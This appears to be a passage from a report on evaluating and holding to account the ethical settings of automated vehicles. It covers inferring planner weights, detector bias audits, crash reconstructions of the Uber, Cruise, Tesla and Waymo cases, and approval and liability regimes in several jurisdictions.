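*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same ratings to monitor a car while it is driving. The monitor checks each of the three ratings at every time step and triggers a search for a new path if any of them drops below 0.7. The planner can then temporarily lower its penalty for entering a lane that the traffic rules forbid.

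The researchers based their limits on studies of cyclists and drivers. The cyclist tolerates a car within 8 metres for 5 seconds, and the driver tolerates being within 12 metres of the cyclist for 10 seconds. In a simulation without the monitor, the car stayed behind the cyclist and the trip took 35 seconds. With the monitor, the driver's rating fell below 0.7 at 11.5 seconds, the car overtook the cyclist, and the trip took 18 seconds.

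An outsider can roughly confirm that timing. The driver's rating falls to 0.7 when e^(−0.2 × extra seconds) = 0.7, which is 1.8 seconds after the ten-second limit, or 11.8 seconds in all. She can also see that the car overtook because the driver had lost time, not because of any danger to the cyclist.

The policymaker's alarm is much less sensitive. On a road with 3.5-metre lanes, a car in the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 metres over the line and has a rating of 0.705. It could stay there indefinitely without triggering the alarm. Using the same 0.7 threshold for everyone is less even-handed than it looks, because it allows the driver less than two seconds of extra waiting but lets the car cross half a lane.

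The monitor also doesn't determine whose reasons should prevail. Suryana and colleagues say that it only signals a conflict, and they leave the choice between new paths to future work. A log of its alarms could still help an evaluator. If 90% of the alarms that led a fleet to overtake came from the driver's rating, she would know to ask the company about that rating. She could also calculate the alarms herself from video, because the ratings depend only on distances and times.

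### What one choice reveals about the weights

An evaluator can also work backwards from the path a car chose to find which weights would have given that path the best score, though a very wide range of weights usually fits.

Take the earlier choice between a close pass and a wide pass, and suppose the planner uses only the Bayes term (average risk) and the equality term (the difference between the two people's risks). The wide pass adds 0.0005 to the Bayes term and takes 0.0070 off the equality term. If *b* and *e* are their weights, the planner takes the wide pass whenever

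0.0070*e* > 0.0005*b*, or *e* > 0.071*b*.

When the car takes the wide pass, an observer learns only that equality has more than about 7% of the weight of average risk. The figure could be 8% or fifty times as much, so the observer can't tell from a video of the pass whether the company barely considered equality or cared about little else.

To narrow the range, the evaluator can make the wide pass riskier for the car's occupant without changing anything else, for example by bringing an oncoming van closer in steps.

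| Occupant's risk in the wide pass | The car takes the wide pass only if *e* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.006 | 7% of *b* |
| 0.007 | 17% of *b* |
| 0.008 | 30% of *b* |
| 0.009 | 50% of *b* |
| 0.010 | 83% of *b* |

If the car goes wide at 0.008 but passes closely at 0.009, *e* lies between 30% and 50% of *b*. A further test at 0.0085, where the threshold is 39%, would roughly halve that range. These five situations would also distinguish between two settings of the Munich planner, if it used only these terms. With the weights from its survey, *e* is about 23% of *b* and the car would switch to the close pass at 0.008, whereas with equal weights it would go wide in all five.

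A planner with more terms needs more varied tests. If this planner also had a maximin term, which counts the greatest harm to anyone, the car might go wide because of that term, even if equality had no weight. Repeating the same overtaking manoeuvre wouldn't show which term was responsible, so the evaluator would need a situation in which the two terms favour different paths, such as one where the pass with more equal risks could also cause the worse injury.

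All this assumes that she and the planner estimate the risks in the same way, which she can't check from outside. Suppose she puts the cyclist's risk in the close pass at 0.009 but the planner puts it at 0.007. If the car goes wide when the occupant's risk is 0.008, she will conclude that *e* is more than 30% of *b*, but on the planner's own figures it must be more than 83%. An error in the software's risk estimate can therefore look like an ethical preference.

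The planner may not use weights at all. A simple rule, such as "go wide unless the occupant's risk is above 0.0085", would produce the same switch. The evaluator should test the inferred weights by using them to predict what the car will do in situations she hasn't tried yet. If the predictions keep failing, she should report the behaviour she measured and drop the claim about weights.

### Setting up the scenarios

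An evaluator can create these situations on a test track with a dummy cyclist on a moving platform and a soft target in place of the van. She should keep the speed, light and road surface as constant as she can. The car may still behave differently between runs, especially near the point where it switches paths, so she needs to repeat each situation and record how often the car takes each path.

The number of repeats depends on how much the car's behaviour varies. Suppose its passing distances have a standard deviation of 15 centimetres, and the evaluator wants to know whether it leaves a child on a bicycle 10 centimetres less room than an adult. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, she needs

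*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 ÷ 10)² ≈ 36

passes of each dummy. A 5-centimetre difference would take 142 of each.

A manufacturer that knows the scenarios in advance can tune the car to them. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when a car was being tested and cut its emissions only then. Evaluators can make this harder by publishing the type of test but not the exact distances, and by comparing the results with their own footage of ordinary street driving. If a car leaves cyclists 1.5 metres on the track but 1.1 metres in similar traffic, the track result is a poor guide to how much room they will get on the road.

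Track tests also can't show how other drivers would have reacted, because the soft van follows a fixed path. A simulator allows many more variations, but without the manufacturer's planner it would test different software from the car's.

### Audits of pedestrian detection

Researchers have tested, without any carmaker's help, whether pedestrian detectors miss some groups of people more often than others. They ran publicly available detectors on street images and counted the people the detectors missed.

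In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern had people label pedestrians in a large collection of American driving images as having lighter or darker skin. The object detectors they tested were on average about five percentage points less accurate for the darker group. Neither the time of day nor how much of each person was hidden explained the gap.

Li, Chen and colleagues followed with a larger audit, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023). They ran eight detectors on 8,311 images and labelled the people in them by age (20,115 labels), gender (16,070) and skin tone (3,513). They reported that detection accuracy was 19.67% higher for adults than for children and 7.52% higher for people with light skin than for those with dark skin. Accuracy differed by only 1.1% between genders. The skin-tone gap grew in images with low brightness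 or contrast.

Their revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, again found a large age gap: the share of children missed was 20.14% higher than the share of adults missed. Its headline findings cover age, and gender at night, but no longer include an overall gap for skin tone. The age gap is probably more dependable than the skin-tone result. It is based on almost six times as many labels, and children take up less of the picture because they are smaller. Skin tone is also harder to label, because the labeller has to judge it from a distant face in uneven light.

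These detectors may not resemble the one in a robotaxi. The researchers used public models and images, whereas companies train on their own recordings. A deployed car may also have lidar and radar, which don't depend on visible colour as a camera does, but a child is a smaller target for any sensor.

A car's detector also gets many frames of each person. Suppose it misses a child in 40% of frames and an adult in 20%. If the misses were independent, it would miss the child five times in a row about 1% of the time and the adult about 0.03% of the time. Both risks are small, but the child's is now 32 times the adult's, rather than twice, as in a single frame. In practice, misses aren't independent, because the same dark coat against the same dark hedge can cause a miss in every frame. The single-image figures therefore aren't enough to work out how often a real car would fail to stop.

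These audits do give an evaluator good reason to ask about a particular car. She could have the company run the labelled images through its own detector while she watches, and compare how often it misses people in each group. If the company refuses, she can drive the whole car towards child-sized and adult-sized dummies and record where it starts to brake. The braking test measures the combined effect of every sensor and frame, which determines whether the car brakes in time for a child, but it can't identify the component at fault.

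### Judging assertiveness from video

In 2026, NHTSA evaluated a real fleet by its behaviour alone. On 6 May it opened an investigation into Avride, which was testing self-driving cars in Dallas and Austin with a human operator in the driver's seat. Some of the cars also carried passengers through Uber. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), covers 16 crashes, with one alleged minor injury.

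Investigators reviewed video of every crash. They saw cars changing lanes into other vehicles or into their path, failing to slow for vehicles that were ahead or entering the lane, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the way. NHTSA wrote that this driving "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

Assertive driving and incompetent driving are different faults. An assertive car detects the other vehicle but moves over anyway, expecting it to give way, so its designers have accepted some risk to another driver to save time. An incompetent car fails to detect the vehicle or misjudges its speed. Hitting a stationary object is hard to explain as assertiveness, but a lane change into a neighbouring car could be either fault, and external video would look much the same in both cases. NHTSA sensibly kept both possibilities open at that stage.

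Looking only at crashes limits what investigators can conclude about assertiveness. They would also need to know how many lane changes the cars made, how often they waited for a gap, and how often other drivers had to brake for them. Whenever an operator took over in time, there was no crash to review, so the videos may understate how often the software made the same mistake.

The video prompted the company to investigate. On 26 June, NHTSA sent Avride a formal request for more information. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that Avride submitted to NHTSA, the company re-examined the incidents along with its records of near misses and of times the automated system disengaged. On 13 August it concluded that the software could move a car sideways without yielding to a vehicle in the next lane or keeping enough distance from it. It recalled the software on all 223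 vehicles.

Avride says the cause was that the system could carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". That sounds more like a mistaken estimate than a deliberate willingness to cut in, but it doesn't identify which estimate was wrong or how large a margin the planner was meant to keep. The recall covers only sideways movements, not the failures to slow down or the problems with stationary objects. It also puts the number of incidents NHTSA cited at 21, not 16.

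Between 5 January and 26 March, Avride released the updates that it says fixed the problem. It finished installing the last of them on 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened, so an evaluator who tested the cars in May would have tested different software from that in many of the videos.

She could still check whether the fix worked. *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a third-party copy of a report filed in June, lists an Avride car that collided with a passenger car while changing lanes. The Avride car was running software version RC-03-27, apparently one release after the last of the updates, RC-03-26. The report doesn't establish who was at fault, and the other driver may have hit a car that was merging properly. To judge the fix, she would need the video of that crash and a sample of ordinary lane changes on the same version.

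## Reconstructing a decision after a crash

A crash investigator with legal powers can learn much more than someone watching video, because she can obtain the car's record of what it detected and planned. She wants to know which setting, if any, produced the manoeuvre, and who chose it. The investigation has six steps, and a failure at one weakens every later step.

| Step | What the investigator does | What she loses if it fails |
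|---|---|---|
| 1. Secure the data | Copies the logs, the video and the base vehicle's own recorders before anyone repairs or updates the car | Every later step rests on witnesses and the company's summary |
| 2. Fix the software version | Identifies the exact code, network parameters and settings that were running | She may end up testing a different car from the one that crashed |
| 3. Rebuild what the system perceived | Puts detections, classifications and predictions on one timeline with the video | She can't tell a failure to detect someone from a decision to accept the risk |
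| 4. Recover the options | Lists the manoeuvres the planner considered and those its design ruled out | A choice can look like a necessity |
| 5. Replay the choice | Runs the same version on the same inputs, then changes one setting at a time | She can't show that the setting made any difference |
| 6. Trace the setting | Finds out who proposed it, who approved it and what they knew | Nobody has to explain it |

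An investigator should first replay the crash data through the software without changing anything. If the software doesn't repeat what the car did, she has the wrong version or incomplete data, and any experiment with the settings would be useless.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

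The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, completed most of the six steps. Uber supplied the recorded data and a playback of the sensor readings. Investigators checked the car's movements against Volvo's own control modules, so they didn't have to take Uber's word for them. They also identified the software version, which the other Volvos in Uber's test fleet were running too. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

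| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
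| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer round her |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The car sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator took the steering wheel |

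The car's sensors detected the pedestrian when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. But each time the system reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions, it couldn't determine that she was moving steadily across the road. It also couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then began what Uber called action suppression, holding off braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real, or until the operator took over. It did not warn her that this had started. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. This is the trade-off between misses and false alarms described earlier for perception, but here the designers handled it by delaying the braking.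 They relied on the operator to respond during that second.

The system also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and braking could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second (a jerk limit). If braking within those limits couldn't prevent the collision, the system was designed not to brake fully, even to make the impact less severe. Removing only the one-second delay would therefore have achieved little, because the car would still have slowed gradually.

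A rough calculation from the timeline separates the effects. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began.

- The car actually hit her at 39 mph.
- If it had started braking immediately, as hard as its limits allowed, it would have hit her at about 30 mph.
- With the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted after the crash (20 instead of 5), it would have hit her at about 22 mph.

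The jerk limit therefore accounted for almost as much of the difference in speed as the other two settings together, although action suppression is easier to describe in a headline. An investigator who stopped at the first questionable setting would have missed the jerk limit.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system still under development, but objected that Uber had also removed other protections. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its braking would have avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the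 crash on a test track with a dummy and got broadly similar results.

Uber ran its own replay with software from September 2018, which classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The replay is some evidence that the later software was better, but it can't show how much each old setting contributed to the crash, because Uber had changed several things at once.

Investigators traced the settings to how Uber was organised. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators often met people crossing in the middle of the road. Uber trained operators for this with motorised dummies, but its software did not account for jaywalkers, and the company had no safety division responsible for catching the mismatch. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

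The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators also contributed, as did Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the place where Herzberg crossed the road.

The public learned about the braking design in stages. In May 2018, Streetsblog USA (2018) quoted NTSB's preliminary report, in which Uber said it disabled emergency braking under computer control to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". NTSB gave a fuller account in November 2019, when it released more than 400 pages of documents (Fortune, 2019). Uber's earlier crash record would not have revealed the design, because in 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode since September 2016, another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

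### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres) and severely injuring her.

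Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. Its engineers spent several days at Cruise reviewing the recorded perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame. They found that the car had correctly tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The failure that worsened her injuries happened after that collision.

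Cruise (2024) filed a law firm's report with California's utilities regulator, and the public version includes Exponent's analysis as an appendix. After a collision, the software estimated the location and severity of the impact and used these estimates to choose how to stop. Pulling over was meant to move the car out of traffic. Cruise redacted many details, including most of the inputs to collision detection, so outside readers can see that the car made this choice but not how confident it had to be.

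That confidence level is an ethical setting. Suppose dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until help arrives (an invented figure). Under the earlier rule for perception thresholds, the car should stay put whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about 1 in 10,000. A car that has just hit a pedestrian could hardly rule out a chance that high.

Cruise's account of the crash then became a second failure. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged her. What Cruise passed on depended on the audience:

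| Audience | What Cruise provided |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | A spoken summary without the dragging; a video that failed before showing it; a full copy of the video later that day; written reports after one day and ten days that left it out |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video, with no mention of the dragging; Cruise and the DMV disagree about how much of it Cruise played |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video and a discussion of the dragging, according to Cruise employees |
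| News media | A video that ended just before the robotaxi hit her |

Cruise's staff planned to let the full video "speak for itself", assuming that officials would watch it and ask questions. Poor internet connections spoiled the plan in three of the meetings. Even with a perfect connection, the video would have been a weak substitute for telling officials about the dragging, which appeared in only one of the nine camera views shown at once during the 45-second video.

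The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. It accused the company of withholding information about the second movement, which the DMV said it had learned of from another agency. Cruise did describe the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in his comments on the law firm's investigation (Smith (2024)).

The law firm, Quinn Emanuel, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead them. The firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed none of the regulators who said that Cruise had withheld information from them. Smith also notes that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but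 none of GM's. A forensic review couldn't conclusively determine which video Cruise had shown the DMV, so the lawyers couldn't settle the most disputed point because of a failure at step 1.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, the one-day report had to describe events after the crash but omitted the dragging. The admission doesn't flatly contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent, because Cruise's summary of that finding refers to the oral briefings, while the charge concerned a written record. Still, anyone who had read only the investigation Cruise paid for would have come away with a milder view than the criminal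 case supports.

Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and accepted a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks the terms. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

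### Benavides v. Tesla

In Tempe, the company handed over its data. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the people suing had to recover it themselves.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so he was still responsible for watching the road. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

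The plaintiffs wanted the data the car had recorded around the time of the crash, but Tesla told them it didn't have the data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then found the data on a chip taken from the car. Tesla later acknowledged in court that it had a copy on its servers. Its lawyers said the company hadn't known about the copy.

Whatever the explanation, the episode shows that outsiders are in a weak position when only the manufacturer can read the car's memory. Without the chip, or someone able to decode it, the plaintiffs would have had to rely on skid marks and McGee's recollection to argue about what Autopilot detected. Few injured people could afford to have the data decoded, as these plaintiffs did.

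In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence more than supported it.

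Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber and its allies argued in a July 2026 brief that the verdict would wrongly require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The Washington Legal Foundation argues in its brief that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment (WLF's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc*, 2026).

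When a jury assigns a percentage of responsibility, it doesn't identify a faulty threshold or weight in the software. An engineer deciding what to change would learn more from the recovered data than from the verdict.

### What would a human driver have done?

After a crash, companies often argue that a human driver would have done no better. This claim can be true and important, but it depends on the speed, attention and reactions someone chooses for that imaginary driver.

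On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model.

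An outsider can work out roughly what that comparison assumes. If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, the robotaxi needs about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the human needs about 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The human therefore starts braking 2 metres later, which at 17 mph is about a quarter of a second. A computer could plausibly react that much sooner, but changing the human's reaction time by a tenth of a second in either direction changes the impact speed by about 2 mph.

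Reaction times vary by far more than that. In its analysis of the Cruise crash, Exponent cited research in which attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to hazards they expected, and 2 to 3 seconds for unexpected ones at night. To check Waymo's figure properly, an outsider would need to know when the child first became visible, how fast the child was running and which reaction time the model used. Waymo's statement gave vehicle speeds but not these inputs, and peer review of a general model doesn't verify the inputs a company uses for one crash.

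The comparison also assumes that the human driver would have been going 17 mph, the same speed as the robotaxi. An attentive driver might have seen the school, the children and the double-parked cars, and slowed to 12 mph. With the same reaction time and braking, that driver would have stopped before reaching the child. So Waymo's car may have reacted better than a person would have and still have been going too fast. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it said it would examine whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, which can't be determined from the model because it takes the car's speed as given.

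NTSB's estimate for Tempe is much easier to check, because NTSB published the inputs. Herzberg was about 243 feet (74 metres) ahead when the car came out of a curve at nearly 45 mph. An attentive driver would have been looking towards her at that point. On that road the car could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity and stop in about 22 metres, so a driver could have waited more than two and a half seconds before braking and still stopped in time. NTSB allowed only 1.9 seconds, which looks cautious.

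It was also cautious in concluding that an attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A driver who took three seconds to react, the slow end of Exponent's night-time range, would still have reached the crossing point at about 27 mph. Readers can redo the calculation with a different reaction time.

### Where each failure lay

| Case | Algorithm | Disclosure | Management |
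|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Discarded her earlier positions; didn't expect jaywalkers; delayed and limited braking | Gave investigators its data, but the public learned of the braking design only after a death | No safety division; one operator instead of two; little supervision |
| Cruise | Misread the impact and pulled over with a person underneath | Left the dragging out of briefings and written reports | Put correcting the media's account ahead of informing regulators |
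| Benavides | The jury held Tesla partly responsible, and Tesla is appealing | Tesla told the plaintiffs it lacked data that was on its servers | Tesla says it didn't know it had the data |
| Waymo | Reacted quickly, but may have been driving too fast for the conditions | Published a comparison without the inputs needed to check it | No specific failure established |

In Uber's case, the first and last columns are hard to separate. Engineers wrote the one-second delay into the software, but it was tolerable only if an alert operator was watching, and managers decided how many operators to employ and how closely to supervise them. If different people had reviewed the code and the staffing separately, they might have accepted both the delay, assuming the operator would intervene, and the single operator, assuming the car could brake for itself.

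Cruise's software failure was easier to separate from its failure to report honestly. Better collision software would have kept the car from dragging the pedestrian, but it wouldn't have changed how the company dealt with regulators after the next serious crash. If Cruise's first report had been honest, NHTSA would have known on the first day that the rest of the fleet might also pull over with someone underneath, though the pedestrian's injuries would have been the same.

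## From an evaluator's findings to someone being held responsible

Suppose an evaluator shows that a fleet's planner gives an injury to an occupant three times the weight of the same injury to a cyclist, and the company confirms it. The company can publish the ratio and keep using it unless somebody has the power to make it justify the choice.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, point out that accountability includes a duty to answer questions even before anything has gone wrong. Disclosure can lead to accountability only if the law names a party that has to answer, entitles a body to ask, sets a standard to judge by, and provides a sanction. Without a standard, a regulator can learn that the ratio is 3 to 1 but has no basis for calling it too high.

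The main approval and liability regimes have all four in some form. They differ more in whether an evaluator must examine how a car divides risk among people or only whether it is safe enough overall.

| Regime | Who answers | Who can ask | Standard | Sanction | Must the evaluator see how the car divides risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Manufacturer | The authority that grants approval | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Refusal or withdrawal of approval | No |
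| EU type approval | Manufacturer | National approval authorities; European Commission | Similar, plus the ban on weighing personal characteristics | Withdrawal, recall, fines | Only to check the ban |
| Germany's 2021 Act | Manufacturer, keeper of the vehicle, technical supervisor | Federal Motor Transport Authority | Technical requirements that put human life first | Loss of the operating permit, fines | Only to check the same ban |
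| Britain's 2024 Act | Authorised self-driving entity; licensed operator | Transport secretary; inspectors after an incident | Statement of safety principles, still in draft | Suspension, fines, prosecution | Probably, if principle 6 of the draft survives |
| US federal law | Manufacturer | NHTSA | Equipment standards; no defect that creates an unreasonable risk | Recall, fines | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, which can include a software supplier | An injured person, through a court | The safety that people are entitled to expect | Compensation | Only if the claim depends on it |

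### Approval before sale

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum's members voted twice on identical requirements because they belong to two overlapping agreements. Parties to the 1958 agreement, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer that gets a car approved in one country can sell it in the others. The United States, China and Canada voted under the 1998 agreement, under which each country decides whether to write the rules into its own law.

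For the first group, the rules become UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. Stopping it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the drafts that went to the vote. To get approval, a manufacturer must write a safety case and have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the driving system's life. The approval authority reviews the safety case and audits the manufacturer's choice of test scenarios. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events. In the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs'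 *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group says the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

This approach suits software that changes often, since no list of track tests could cover everything a car might do. But it leaves part of the standard to the manufacturer. Under the draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they define a competent and careful driver, and no approach counts as better than another. As with Waymo's comparison after the Santa Monica crash, the result can depend on the reaction time assumed for that driver, so an authority should ask for results using several reaction times. The countries expect to vote on the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), so authorities may have to judge the first applications before it is final.

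The comparison with a careful driver is also based on overall safety, so a manufacturer could show that its fleet causes fewer total injuries than careful drivers do, even if it injures more cyclists. An authority could reasonably object that a careful driver doesn't endanger cyclists to protect passengers, but it would have to think of the objection itself and ask for injury figures by type of road user.

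Much therefore depends on the authority's skill. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the provisions on authorities' competencies would also cover countries that only receive vehicles approved elsewhere. Britain's representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval. A cyclist in a receiving country may therefore depend on experts in the country where the manufacturer chose to apply for approval.

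The EU already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation requires audits and reports on vehicles in use, much as the UN rules do. As adopted in 2022, it also gives an indicative target for new systems of one death per 10 million hours of operation. In November 2026 manufacturers could still register no more than 1,500 driverless cars of each model a year in the EU, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026).

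If 1,500 cars each drove ten hours a day, they would drive about 5.5 million hours a year in total. At the suggested rate, they would kill someone about every 22 months. That figure would be the same whether all the dead were passengers or all were cyclists, and apart from the ban on weighing personal characteristics, the approval test doesn't require the authority to check how the deaths are divided between such groups.

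The EU's AI Act mostly leaves vehicles to vehicle-approval law, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. Until it writes those rules, an evaluator who wants a carmaker's technical file has to rely on existing approval law.

Since the diesel emissions scandal, the Commission has been able to fine a manufacturer under that law up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the approval rules, or up to €45 million for a full year's quota of 1,500 cars. But it can fine a company only for breaking a rule, and no rule limits the ratio of 3 to 1.

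### Who answers in Germany and Britain

Germany's Act, in force since July 2021, divides duties among the manufacturer, the vehicle's keeper (usually its owner) and a technical supervisor. The supervisor is a person who can switch the system off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The Federal Motor Transport Authority issues the operating permit and can demand stored driving data from the keeper.

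The keeper is also liable for injuries even when not at fault, so an injured cyclist can get compensation without finding out how the planner works. But the keeper's insurer pays, and neither the keeper nor the insurer chose the weights. Similarly, if the supervisor approves a close pass that the software proposes, the record will include her name but may not include the name of whoever set the passing distance.

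Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places responsibility closer to those who design the car. Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. If nobody in the car has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator also has duties. A person who has handed over the driving as intended is generally immune from prosecution for what the car then does.

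The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give false safety information to the government or withhold it, and the offence is more serious if a death or serious injury follows. A company that left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its reports, as Cruise did, could be prosecuted for it in Britain.

Under the same Act, the transport secretary can appoint inspectors to investigate incidents. Their role is to understand and reduce risks, and the Act excludes establishing blame or liability from it. Aviation has long separated safety investigations from blame in this way, because engineers speak more freely to someone who isn't building a case against them. But an inspector who discovered the ratio of 3 to 1 could only report it. Someone else would have to decide whether to suspend the car's authorisation or fine the company, and the finding would have no consequences if nobody acted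 on the report.

Britain comes closest to requiring an evaluator to look at how a car divides risk. To check compliance with principle 6 of the draft, the regulator needs at least the injuries and distances for each group, not just a total. Before deployment there are no injuries to count, so it would have to rely on simulations or the planner's weights. None of this has been tested in practice, because the full framework isn't in place yet.

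### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and they don't need approval before selling them. NHTSA checks afterwards if it has doubts. A company may not issue the certificate if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know the certificate is false or misleading.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began running its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, in Austin, Texas. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day. The query covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), though Texas had registered only 45, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*. The agency wants to examine the data and procedures behind Tesla's certificate, including whether Tesla decided that some standards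 don't apply to a car with no driver.

A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla an order with 21 questions, according to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026). The clearest problem is that the braking standard requires a foot control for the service brakes, and the Cybercab has none. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted a temporary steering wheel and pedals for certification and then removed them.

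Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, instead applied for an exemption from parts of eight standards for a similar vehicle. It accepted a limit of 2,500 vehicles a year and removed or covered its claims of full compliance. Self-certification has no such limit and involves no wait.
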